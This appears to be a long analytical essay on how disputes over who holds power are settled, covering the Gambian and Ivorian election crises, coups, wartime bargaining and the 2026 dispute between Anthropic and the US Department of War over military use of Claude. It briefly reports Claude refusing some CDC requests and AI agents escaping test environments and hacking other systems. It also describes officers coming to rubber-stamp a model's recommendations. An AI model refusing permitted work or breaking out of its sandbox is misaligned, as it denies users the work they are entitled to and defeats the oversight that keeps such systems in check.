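| Forces against him | Former northern rebels, helped at the end by UN and French air strikes | About 8,000 West African troops |
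| End of the dispute | Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo on April 11, 2011 | Jammeh flew into exile on January 21, 2017 |
| Deaths | About 3,000 | No reported combat deaths before he left |

Jammeh had much less chance of winning a war than Gbagbo did. The force at his border was four times the size of his army, and Senegal surrounds Gambia except on the coast. Gbagbo's army had held off the northern rebels for years, and he could show his officers a court ruling in his favor. He also had more reason to doubt the threat from ECOWAS. Nigeria, its strongest member, was busy with its own election, and Ghana had said it would not send troops. Jammeh had also conceded in public, so every Gambian officer knew that the others had heard him admit defeat. Both men received offers of exile, so those offers do not explain why only one of them left.

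We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences mattered, because the countries differed in all of them at once. The outcomes might also have differed by chance. If every such dispute had a one-in-two chance of war, half of all pairs would contain exactly one war. The cases do support the narrower conclusions that foreign recognition alone removed neither incumbent and that, at least once, a large enough threat of force made fighting unnecessary.

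### Coups and the appearance of success

Many soldiers probably stopped supporting Gbagbo and Jammeh because they expected the two leaders to lose. According to Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), similar expectations decide most coups. Singh, a political scientist, compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants. His main example is Ghana, which has had about ten coups and coup attempts (Anderson 2016).

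Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that joining the wrong side is very dangerous. They look for signs of which way everyone else will go, like the hundred garrison commanders who would each declare for the president only if enough others did. Plotters therefore try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, a claim that becomes true if enough officers believe it and join. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

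This is why plotters rush to the radio station. In June 1979, soldiers in Ghana freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who was on trial for a failed mutiny three weeks earlier, and he went on the air to announce a takeover. The two sides fought over the station, and the government fell that day. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, yet their coup collapsed in three days. They left Boris Yeltsin free to rally opponents from the top of a tank, and their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference.

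The strongest statistical support for Singh's theory is that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. Senior officers can call meetings, sound out their colleagues and speak as if the whole army were behind them. But they also command more troops and know more about the government's defenses, so they would also succeed more often if coups were ordinary tests of strength. Cases like Moscow are better evidence for Singh's theory, because the side with far more soldiers lost.

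About half of coup attempts fail. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who keep a widely used dataset, counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least a week. Neither their dataset nor Singh's can show how often plots succeed overall, because many conspirators give up before their plots become known.

The number of people killed in coups varies widely. Many coups kill nobody, which fits Singh's view that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other. The Moscow attempt killed three civilians, while the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 killed about 250 people, not counting the plotters. The Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster and made a presenter read their statement, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered by video call on a private channel and asked people to take to the streets. Phones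 and private channels probably make it harder to "make a fact" now. In Benin in December 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed the president, but loyal troops with Nigerian air support defeated them the same day. Another group held parts of Niger's capital for about a day in August 2026.

Singh argued in the Journal of Democracy in 2022 that norms against coups were eroding, although coups were not making a comeback. According to his theory, this erosion should help plotters, because an officer who no longer expects his colleagues to refuse has less reason to refuse.

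A successful coup therefore mainly shows what officers believed about one another for a day or two. An observer would learn very little from the general's takeover about what the dockworkers or the people of the mountain province thought of him.

### Whether battles shorten wars

Wars last longer than coups and give the two sides more chances to learn who is stronger. According to Eric Min's *Fighting and Bargaining Across Two Centuries of International Conflict* (2020), two-thirds of wars between states in the past two hundred years ended in a negotiated settlement. The bargaining models predict that battles help produce these settlements by bringing the two sides' estimates of their relative strength closer together.

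Alex Weisiger tested this with data on when soldiers died in every war on a standard list of interstate wars. In *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), he found that settlement becomes more likely after more extensive fighting, but not after a brief burst of intense fighting, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their results have worsened. He also found that some governments learn by replacing their leaders. New leaders without ties to whoever began the war tend to come to power when it is going badly, and to end it, especially in autocracies.

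Weisiger's earlier work on 103 interstate wars since the Napoleonic era supports the theory of commitment problems. He used the change in the two sides' relative strength over the ten years before each war as a rough guide to how much they expected it to change later. His model predicts that wars after a small shift have a median length of less than two months, and that only 6 percent last more than a year. After a large shift, the median is about half a year, and more than a third last over a year. The measure is imperfect because it misses fears about what a state has not yet done, such as Britain's fears about Russia before the Crimean War.

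*Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay, 2008) covers 379 twentieth-century battles between 35 pairs of enemies. If both sides learned more about who would win with each day of combat, the chance of peace should generally rise as a war goes on. It rose for the first 30 or 40 days of combat, then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days, a war was less likely to end than after its first battle. Ramsay's explanation is that bluffing governments settle early, which leaves those that would fight even if they knew everything about each other.

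Unexpectedly lopsided battles made little difference to the chance of peace. The most extreme ones seemed to raise it from about 8 to 25 percent, but Ramsay could not rule out coincidence. His data come from a US Army collection that mostly covers Western powers and Israel and leaves out naval battles. In his data, the Russo-Japanese War therefore ends with the land battle at Mukden, though the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima more than two months later.

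Min's (2021) *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* is a larger collection, covering 1,708 battles in 97 wars. Min found that new battlefield results promote settlement, while stagnation makes it less likely. This is evidence against the popular idea that enemies make peace once they reach a painful stalemate.

*Words of War* (Min, 2025) uses daily records of negotiations in 92 wars and scores how one-sided the previous sixty days of battles had been. Before 1945, each one-point rise in this score made talks 27 percent more likely to end the war. After 1945, the estimate is about 120 percent, with a plausible range of 18 to 316 percent. The two wars the book compares in detail show the same pattern. Greece and Turkey did not negotiate in 1897 until the Turks were clearly winning. In Cyprus in 1974, outsiders arranged talks almost constantly, but these ended the fighting only after Turkey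 had taken much more territory.

These studies suggest that a run of one-sided results helps to end wars, but a single surprise usually doesn't. They agree much less about why some wars go on for years. Early results may also have a different effect. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, showed mathematically that a few battles with misleading results can leave the risk of war higher than if nobody had learned anything.

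### How much a victory says about allegiance

A claimant has broad allegiance if most soldiers, officials and citizens believe in the claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that claimants with broad allegiance win 60 percent of contests and those without it win 40 percent. An observer who knows nothing about the general would give even odds that he has broad allegiance.

Now imagine 200 such claimants, 100 of each kind, each fighting one contest. Sixty of those with broad allegiance win, and so do forty of those without it. Of the 100 winners, 60 have broad allegiance, so news of a victory should raise the observer's estimate from 50 to just 60 percent. In general,

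odds after a win = odds before × (chance of winning with allegiance ÷ chance without it)

The ratio in this example is 1.5. If the observer had started at 20 percent, a win would raise the estimate to about 27 percent. Five wins in a row would raise an estimate of 50 percent to 88 percent if the contests were independent, but they rarely are, because whoever takes the capital in the first contest has its treasury and radio station in the second.

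Broad allegiance is also only perceived legitimacy. Suppose that 70 percent of claimants with broad allegiance have the right to rule, compared with 30 percent of those without it, and that winning is evidence of that right only because it is evidence of broad allegiance. Winning then raises the chance that a claimant has the right to rule from 50 to 54 percent.

Allegiance is harder to infer from the result of a real war, because victory has other causes. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military strength as predictors of victory in interstate wars, and found that military strength was the best. Democracies win more of their wars than autocracies. People may fight harder for a government they chose, but Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, attribute the difference to autocrats' troubled relations with their generals, which keep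 the generals from using their expertise in battle.

A victory won with foreign help can provide almost no evidence of popular support. ECOWAS's 8,000 troops could have installed Barrow whether or not most Gambians supported him. The ballot count was the best evidence that more voters wanted Barrow than Jammeh.

### Traditions that treated victory as proof of right

People who treat victory as proof of right are in effect using a very different ratio. If God always gives victory to the side in the right, a single win settles any dispute.

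Medieval European courts used trial by battle on this theory, in both criminal cases and land disputes. In England, the parties to a land dispute often hired champions, so the result could depend on who could afford the better fighter. In 731, the Lombard king Liutprand wrote that he was unsure about the judgment of God and had heard of many people losing just cases in combat, but that his people's custom prevented him from abolishing the practice. In 1818, an Englishman accused of murder demanded battle with the victim's brother and went free when the brother declined. England abolished trial by battle the next year.

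Henry VII told Parliament that he held the English throne by inheritance and by the judgment of God, who had given him victory over Richard III at Bosworth on August 22, 1485. Yet he dated his reign from August 21, so that he could treat the men who had fought for Richard as traitors. Treating them that way would have been unjust if the battle had made him king, because they would have fought him before he held the throne.

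After the Zhou overthrew China's Shang dynasty in the eleventh century BCE, they said that Heaven had withdrawn its mandate from a wicked king. Because the doctrine held that Heaven removes bad rulers, a successful rebellion could count as evidence that the old ruler had deserved to fall.

The philosopher Mencius treated the people's opinion as better evidence of legitimacy than victory in battle, which made his test much closer to an election. When the king of Qi conquered the neighboring state of Yan in fifty days, he told Mencius that human strength alone could not have done it, and that Heaven might punish him if he did not keep the territory. Mencius answered that he should keep it only if this pleased the people of Yan. The king stayed, the people of Yan rebelled, and the king said he was ashamed to face Mencius.

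### What can replace fighting

A fair vote measures allegiance far better than a battle does. If the more popular of two candidates wins the count 95 percent of the time, an observer who gave each a 50 percent chance of being more popular can be 95 percent confident in the winner's popularity after the count. Przeworski has argued that voting is also a rough test of power, because the losers learn how many people would oppose them in a fight. The test is poor if the minority has most of the weapons.

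The losers also have to believe the count. In Gambia, voters drop marbles into metal drums, and in 2016 officials counted them at each polling station, so party agents could add up the totals themselves. Côte d'Ivoire also had copies of its tally sheets, but its electoral commission and its Constitutional Council announced different winners. Rivals therefore need to agree beforehand on who makes the final decision. They also need to expect that if they lose, they will remain free and be able to run again. When one of Barrow's allies told a newspaper that the new government would prosecute Jammeh within a year, she gave him a strong reason to stay in office.

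Strikes and demonstrations can show how many people will take risks for a claimant, and they give soldiers a chance to change sides. In the Philippines in February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won an election that the opposition called fraudulent. Two of his senior defense officials rebelled, huge crowds surrounded their bases to protect them, and Marcos fled three days after the revolt began.

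Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them aimed at changing a regime or ending an occupation. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. This may be partly because people turn to violence against the most brutal regimes. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent revolutions had fallen below 34 percent since 2010.

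Mass protest depends on soldiers being unwilling to shoot. In Abidjan in March 2011, soldiers fired on a march of women who supported Ouattara and killed seven. Myanmar's army shot protesters on a much larger scale after its coup in 2021, and many protesters took up arms.

Barbara Walter found that between 1940 and 1990, enemies negotiated an end to 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. She attributes the difference to a commitment problem. To make peace, rivals within one country usually have to merge or disband their armies, and a side that disarms can no longer enforce the deal. An outside power can solve this problem if it promises to protect both sides and they believe the promise.

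Outsiders can press enemies to talk much more easily than they can protect them afterward, but pressing them achieves less. *Words of War* records 189 rounds of talks. Those that outsiders pushed for ended the war 15 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for talks the enemies sought themselves. This gap may arise because outsiders get involved in harder cases, though Min found little sign that they choose the most hopeless wars and found that they often step in early, before much fighting.

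The guarantee in Gambia worked because the troops were close by, far outnumbered Jammeh's army and had the support of all his neighbors. On the day he left, ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN also promised to work to protect his safety, his lawful property and his right to return home. Barrow's government said it had never agreed to this, and it later seized and sold much of his property. In December 2024, ECOWAS leaders approved a special court to try crimes committed under his rule. His victims had waited many years for such a court, but the next president who loses an election and is promised similar protection will have reason to doubt the promise.

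## Governments and AI companies: the 2026 dispute over military use of Claude

Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, makes Claude, a family of AI models that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its product. The dispute involved threats, a deadline and an order from President Trump. But unlike the general and the president in the earlier example, both sides were prepared to obey the courts.

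### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. The department seemed content with these terms for a long time. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

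That fall, during talks about a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth required such a clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed letting Claude make lethal decisions alone because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, and he offered to work with the department on improving it. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind. In a statement reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. A promise to obey the law does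 not answer this objection, because Amodei thought the law itself was inadequate.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was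 essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also forbade anyone who did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI, a rival, reached its own agreement with the department that evening.

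The talks continued anyway. On March 4, Anthropic received the letter confirming its designation. The same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified it, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in San Francisco on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while reviewing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges thought the financial harm to one company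 mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the department gets AI during a war. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defense procurement provision of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
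| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do to a system | Sabotage it or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's work stands |

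The statutes differ enough that both courts could be right about what each one requires. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the Washington majority, held that the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does, not why. An Associated Press report on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, notes that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the 2018 law required malicious intent too, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

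The courts are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin noted that nobody in the department had called Anthropic untrustworthy or mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. Michael's memo then gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that it acted only when the company refused the contract term. Both the public criticism and the refusal probably motivated the government. Lin's explanation fits the ban on all business with military contractors much better, because a department that only wanted an unrestricted model could have let the contract end and bought one elsewhere. The Yale Journal on Regulation makes a similar point about the 2018 law, which the department rarely uses and chose over ordinary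 procurement channels.

The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas cited such refusals as evidence that Claude might fail the military too. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record showed the agency was unhappy with the result.

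The other incident concerned a military operation abroad, which a Semafor report quoted by Stratechery identifies as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a defense software company, who took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department so before the designation. Katsas thought the episode had still left the department uncertain whether Claude would do as it was asked. That uncertainty is a real problem for a commander in the middle of a raid, whatever anyone at Anthropic intended.

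But the technical evidence makes the danger look smaller. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. A refusal would have to come from the way Anthropic trained the model, and the department and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. Tests can miss rare behavior, but that risk is the same with any supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she and Katsas suggested then that unpredictable AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to see a risk. On that reasoning, a future secretary could exclude almost any AI company he distrusted.

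The department may therefore keep removing Claude and may stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but Lin's ruling bars it from restricting their other dealings with Anthropic. Other agencies remain free to use Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

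### Right, power and lawful means

People who argue about the dispute often treat three separate claims as one: that the government has the right to decide how the military uses AI, that it can compel a company to help, and that Hegseth's measures were lawful. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two. Similarly, a landlord may be owed rent and be able to change the locks, but changing them may still be illegal.

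Hardly anyone disputed the government's right to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that these decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. He claimed that Anthropic did not have to sell its product for uses it thought unsafe or wrong. This is a liberty to refuse, which is much weaker than authority over the military. The two restrictions applied to the department's use of Claude only because the companies supplying it had agreed to them, and Lin said the department was free to choose another vendor.

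The government had great power over its own staff. Within a week of Trump's post, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked Claude, the Treasury had removed it, and State Department officials had told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". They did not wait for a legal finding, and Lin later held that most of the agencies had acted unlawfully. As Weber would have expected, civil servants acted on a social media post because they are used to treating a president's instructions as valid.

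The government could also frighten Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred businesses asked the company what the designation meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it at least half its revenue from defense-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

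The government punished Anthropic, but the company still refused the department's request to drop the two restrictions. The Defense Production Act might have forced it to comply, but Hegseth chose the designation instead. Anthropic could only withhold Claude from the department, which gave it little power while OpenAI was willing to sell.

Anthropic's position soon improved. On April 7 it announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei was discussing possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and news reports said NASA and the National Security Agency had started using the model. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had told its offices about six weeks earlier to remove Anthropic's products.

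Several things probably kept the dispute from going further. Unlike two rivals for one presidency, a supplier and a customer can part, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Each side also had something the other wanted. And the government appealed Lin's March order without asking for an emergency suspension. If agencies had ignored the order, as Ian Smith's government ignored the Privy Council, Anthropic would have had a favorable judgment and no way to enforce it.

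### Whether a state can tolerate an independent power

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks the legal arguments miss the main point. He starts from Amodei's remark that letting China buy advanced AI chips is a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and asks what would follow if AI were that powerful. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. A private company that had a comparable weapon and insisted on the final say over its use would be building a power base to rival the US military. Thompson argues that no government would allow this, so either Anthropic leaves the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

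Thompson also prefers elected officials to executives, but he insists that this argument rests on what people with guns will put up with, not on that preference. He does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he thought Hegseth's ban on all business with the company went beyond the law.

Thompson's argument is hard to test as a prediction so far, because he grants that present models do not rival the military and could say that the crisis he has in mind has not arrived. But the government had more than the two options he gives it. Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic had neither submitted nor ceased to exist. The department bought from a competitor, and other officials kept working with Anthropic. A state with several suppliers can tolerate one that refuses it. It would be much less tolerant if a single company had a model far ahead of the rest that nobody could copy, so competition among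 AI companies affects public authority as well as prices.

Thompson's reasoning also resembles the commitment problem. If a company will be too strong to control in five years, a government has a reason to act against it now, even if the company has done nothing hostile and promises to behave. The remedies are similar too. The company could give up some of the power it expects to gain, for instance by letting the government inspect its models or accepting a law on how officials may use them, but it would have to do so in a way it could not easily reverse.

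Thompson's argument fails to show who is entitled to decide. He writes that might makes right, but force does not give anyone that entitlement, and nothing in his reasoning depends on the government having won an election. Suppose the general asked an AI company to find everyone in the capital who had voted for the president, and the company refused. Thompson's argument would apply equally to the general, who could not tolerate an independent power either and would also have the guns.

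### Elected leaders or corporate executives

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, does base his argument on elections. In a post that Stratechery quotes, he asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He thinks even a simple-sounding restriction hands decisions to the company, because someone has to interpret it. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defense, someone must decide whether that covers protecting an aircraft during an attack, or parking a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards the United States as an aggressor. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive for deciding such questions badly, as they can a president.

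The point about definitions is strong. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Under that arrangement, an officer with minutes to act would have needed a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, but an offer to consider exceptions by telephone comes close to what Luckey describes. A contract with no exceptions would avoid the telephone call, though the two sides could still disagree about what the contract covers.

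"Any lawful use" also needs interpreting, and the department's own lawyers would interpret it first. Thompson recalls that the NSA's surveillance programs, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, rested on aggressive and creative readings of the law. Voters can punish an administration for such readings only if they find out about them. Luckey's recent work raises the same difficulty. In September, Hegseth named him a co-leader of Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory effort on future military technology, alongside Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. Three watchdog groups sued over its closed meetings, and according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), a federal judge ordered the Pentagon in November to preserve its records. Even if Luckey is right about elected authority, his post gives an unelected executive influence over the military.

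His argument also proves less than he needs. The right to command an army does not include a right to everyone's labor and products. An engineer who refuses to work on missiles is not regulating the armed forces, even if the missile program suffers. Elected leaders can override such a refusal by passing a law, and the Defense Production Act may already allow it in some cases. But members of Congress are elected leaders too, and Lin held that Hegseth had exceeded what Congress authorized. Anyone who believes elected representatives should decide has reason to want cabinet secretaries to stay within the laws those representatives passed.

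Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, makes a more modest case for it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product, because planners then cannot be sure what they have bought. That is a good reason to end the contract, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons systems, but it does not justify forbidding a defense contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

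### Objections to the government's methods

In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders criticize both sides (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). They argue that a buyer with unusual needs and a seller with scruples failed to agree, which happens in procurement all the time, and that only the threats were out of place. Nobody, they point out, expects the tanks and grenades the Pentagon buys to come with ethical restrictions. They also regard Amodei's stand as mostly posturing, since a reputation for morality attracts customers and Anthropic knew what it was doing when it took defense money. If the public does not want the military to use AI for mass surveillance, they say, it should get Congress to forbid it, because a company's good intentions offer little protection.

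Their account depends on the leading models being nearly interchangeable. They report that users prefer one company's best model to another company's second or tenth best only about six times in ten. That view was reasonable on March 3, but the government's interest in Mythos a few weeks later suggests that a single company can sometimes have something officials badly want. The government then loses more by walking away, and also by letting the company set terms. Their remedy still applies, however, because a law against a particular kind of surveillance would bind the department whichever model it used.

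The political scientist Henry Farrell is more interested in how the threats would affect everyone else. His *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, written for Programmable Mutter before the deadline passed, draws on the sociologist Marion Fourcade's work showing how much governments now depend on private firms for data and the means to analyze it. The administration wanted to give contractors more public work and also concentrate authority in the president. Farrell thinks these aims conflict, because each function a contractor takes over gives it more say over whether the president's orders are carried out.

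He illustrates this with a conversation between Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was providing satellite internet to Ukraine. Kahl thanked Musk for his efforts and pleaded for a few weeks to arrange a contract, because he feared that Musk might otherwise switch the service off. Musk had much more power over the government in that conversation than Anthropic did in February, although he wasn't asking for restrictions on principle or making a public argument about autonomous weapons.

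Farrell warns that a power to crush uncooperative companies would pass to the next administration. A Democratic president could use it against Musk or Palantir, and businesspeople close to the present government may be the most exposed, because they run systems the government cannot do without. He does not recommend using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, though he thinks such sweeping powers could make it easier for a later administration to undo the corruption he sees in Trump's. Nobody yet knows whether a later administration would use them. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes his concern more pressing, since a secretary of either party could now exclude a supplier without showing that the supplier meant harm.

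Opposition to the designation extended beyond the administration's usual critics. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's 2025 AI action plan as a White House adviser, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several think tanks and technology writers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists briefs on Anthropic's side from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

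### What authorizes an AI company

Defending Anthropic's refusal requires showing only that a company may decline to sell. This defense is harder to apply to much else that AI companies do. They decide what their models will refuse to discuss, how the models balance privacy against helpfulness, and which governments may buy them, and these choices affect people who never signed a contract. The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that such power needs a justification for who holds it, as well as for how and to what ends they use it. A company with good aims and careful procedures could still be the wrong body to decide.

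Property law lets a company build and sell a model, and its customers agree to its terms, at least on paper. Neither the law nor that agreement gives the company authority over a citizen whose benefits office relies on the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, but no public voted for it. That is tolerable while people can choose among several models and legislatures can overrule all the companies. It becomes much harder to accept if most people come to deal with their government through one model. The same objection would apply if a ministry wrote the document and kept it secret.

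David Estlund has pointed out that being right about something does not make a person anyone's boss. Likewise, an AI system would not gain authority just by being more capable than the people it advises. Suppose Claude could tell armed men from civilians in drone footage more accurately than any officer. By Raz's test, officers would have good reason to rely on its identifications. Whether to fire is a separate question, which depends on how many civilian deaths a military aim can justify and who will be accountable for them.

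A model might still acquire de facto authority without anyone deciding to put it in charge. If an officer approves four hundred recommendations in a row and none turns out badly, she may stop checking them, and after a year her unit may treat the model's output as an order. Keeping a human in the loop does not prevent this unless that person has the time and standing to reject the model's recommendations.

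### A request and a regulator

In early December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, The New York Times reported. Each company had used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet, and each had told the government first. Their joint statement of December 5 did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards against models that might help someone develop new attacks.

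The NSA's request showed how far companies will cooperate when the government does not invoke a law, and they complied in part. Both sides wanted to keep the findings from criminals, so neither needed to find out what would happen if the companies refused. The request provides little evidence about whether the NSA has a right to stop such research. If the agency had ordered a halt, a court would have had to say which statute allowed it, and the companies might have fought the order even though they were willing to comply partly with a request. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the work down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

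The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has more formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

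Such a case would first test whether the Commission had the right to act. Some lawyers think the act's exemption for research covers the experiments in question, which would leave the Commission with no authority over them however serious the hacking was. The companies can put that argument to the Commission and then to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce a fine. They also know the maximum penalty in advance, whereas Anthropic learned from a social media post that it might lose every customer who did business with the Pentagon. A company that lost in court could then test the Commission's power by withdrawing its models from Europe rather than changing them. Enforcing the law would then also harm European hospitals and ministries that had come to depend on those models.

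## Rival states and advanced AI: whether strength can be tested without war

Unlike Anthropic and the Pentagon, which could take their dispute to judges both were prepared to obey, the United States and China have no such judge for their rivalry over AI, so each has to estimate the other's strength and decide how far to trust its promises. As in the bargaining models, the two governments may disagree about who is stronger because each has information it wants to hide, or they may expect the balance of power to shift so far that no deal would last. Most of the research on this concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Claims about wars over superintelligence are forecasts that cannot be checked against similar past cases.

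### Strength that is hard to count

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than missile silos, which are visible in satellite photographs, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about how AI had changed the balance of power. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Citing Fearon, Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides could go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

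A foreign government can study the models that American companies sell, but it learns much less about the ones they have not released. Some abilities also lose their value when a government demonstrates them. Suppose an American agency's AI finds a flaw in the software that controls a rival's power stations. If the agency describes the flaw to prove its strength, the rival's engineers will fix it. If the agency gives no details, the rival has little reason to believe the claim. The president had the same problem with the airport commander who had secretly promised to change sides.

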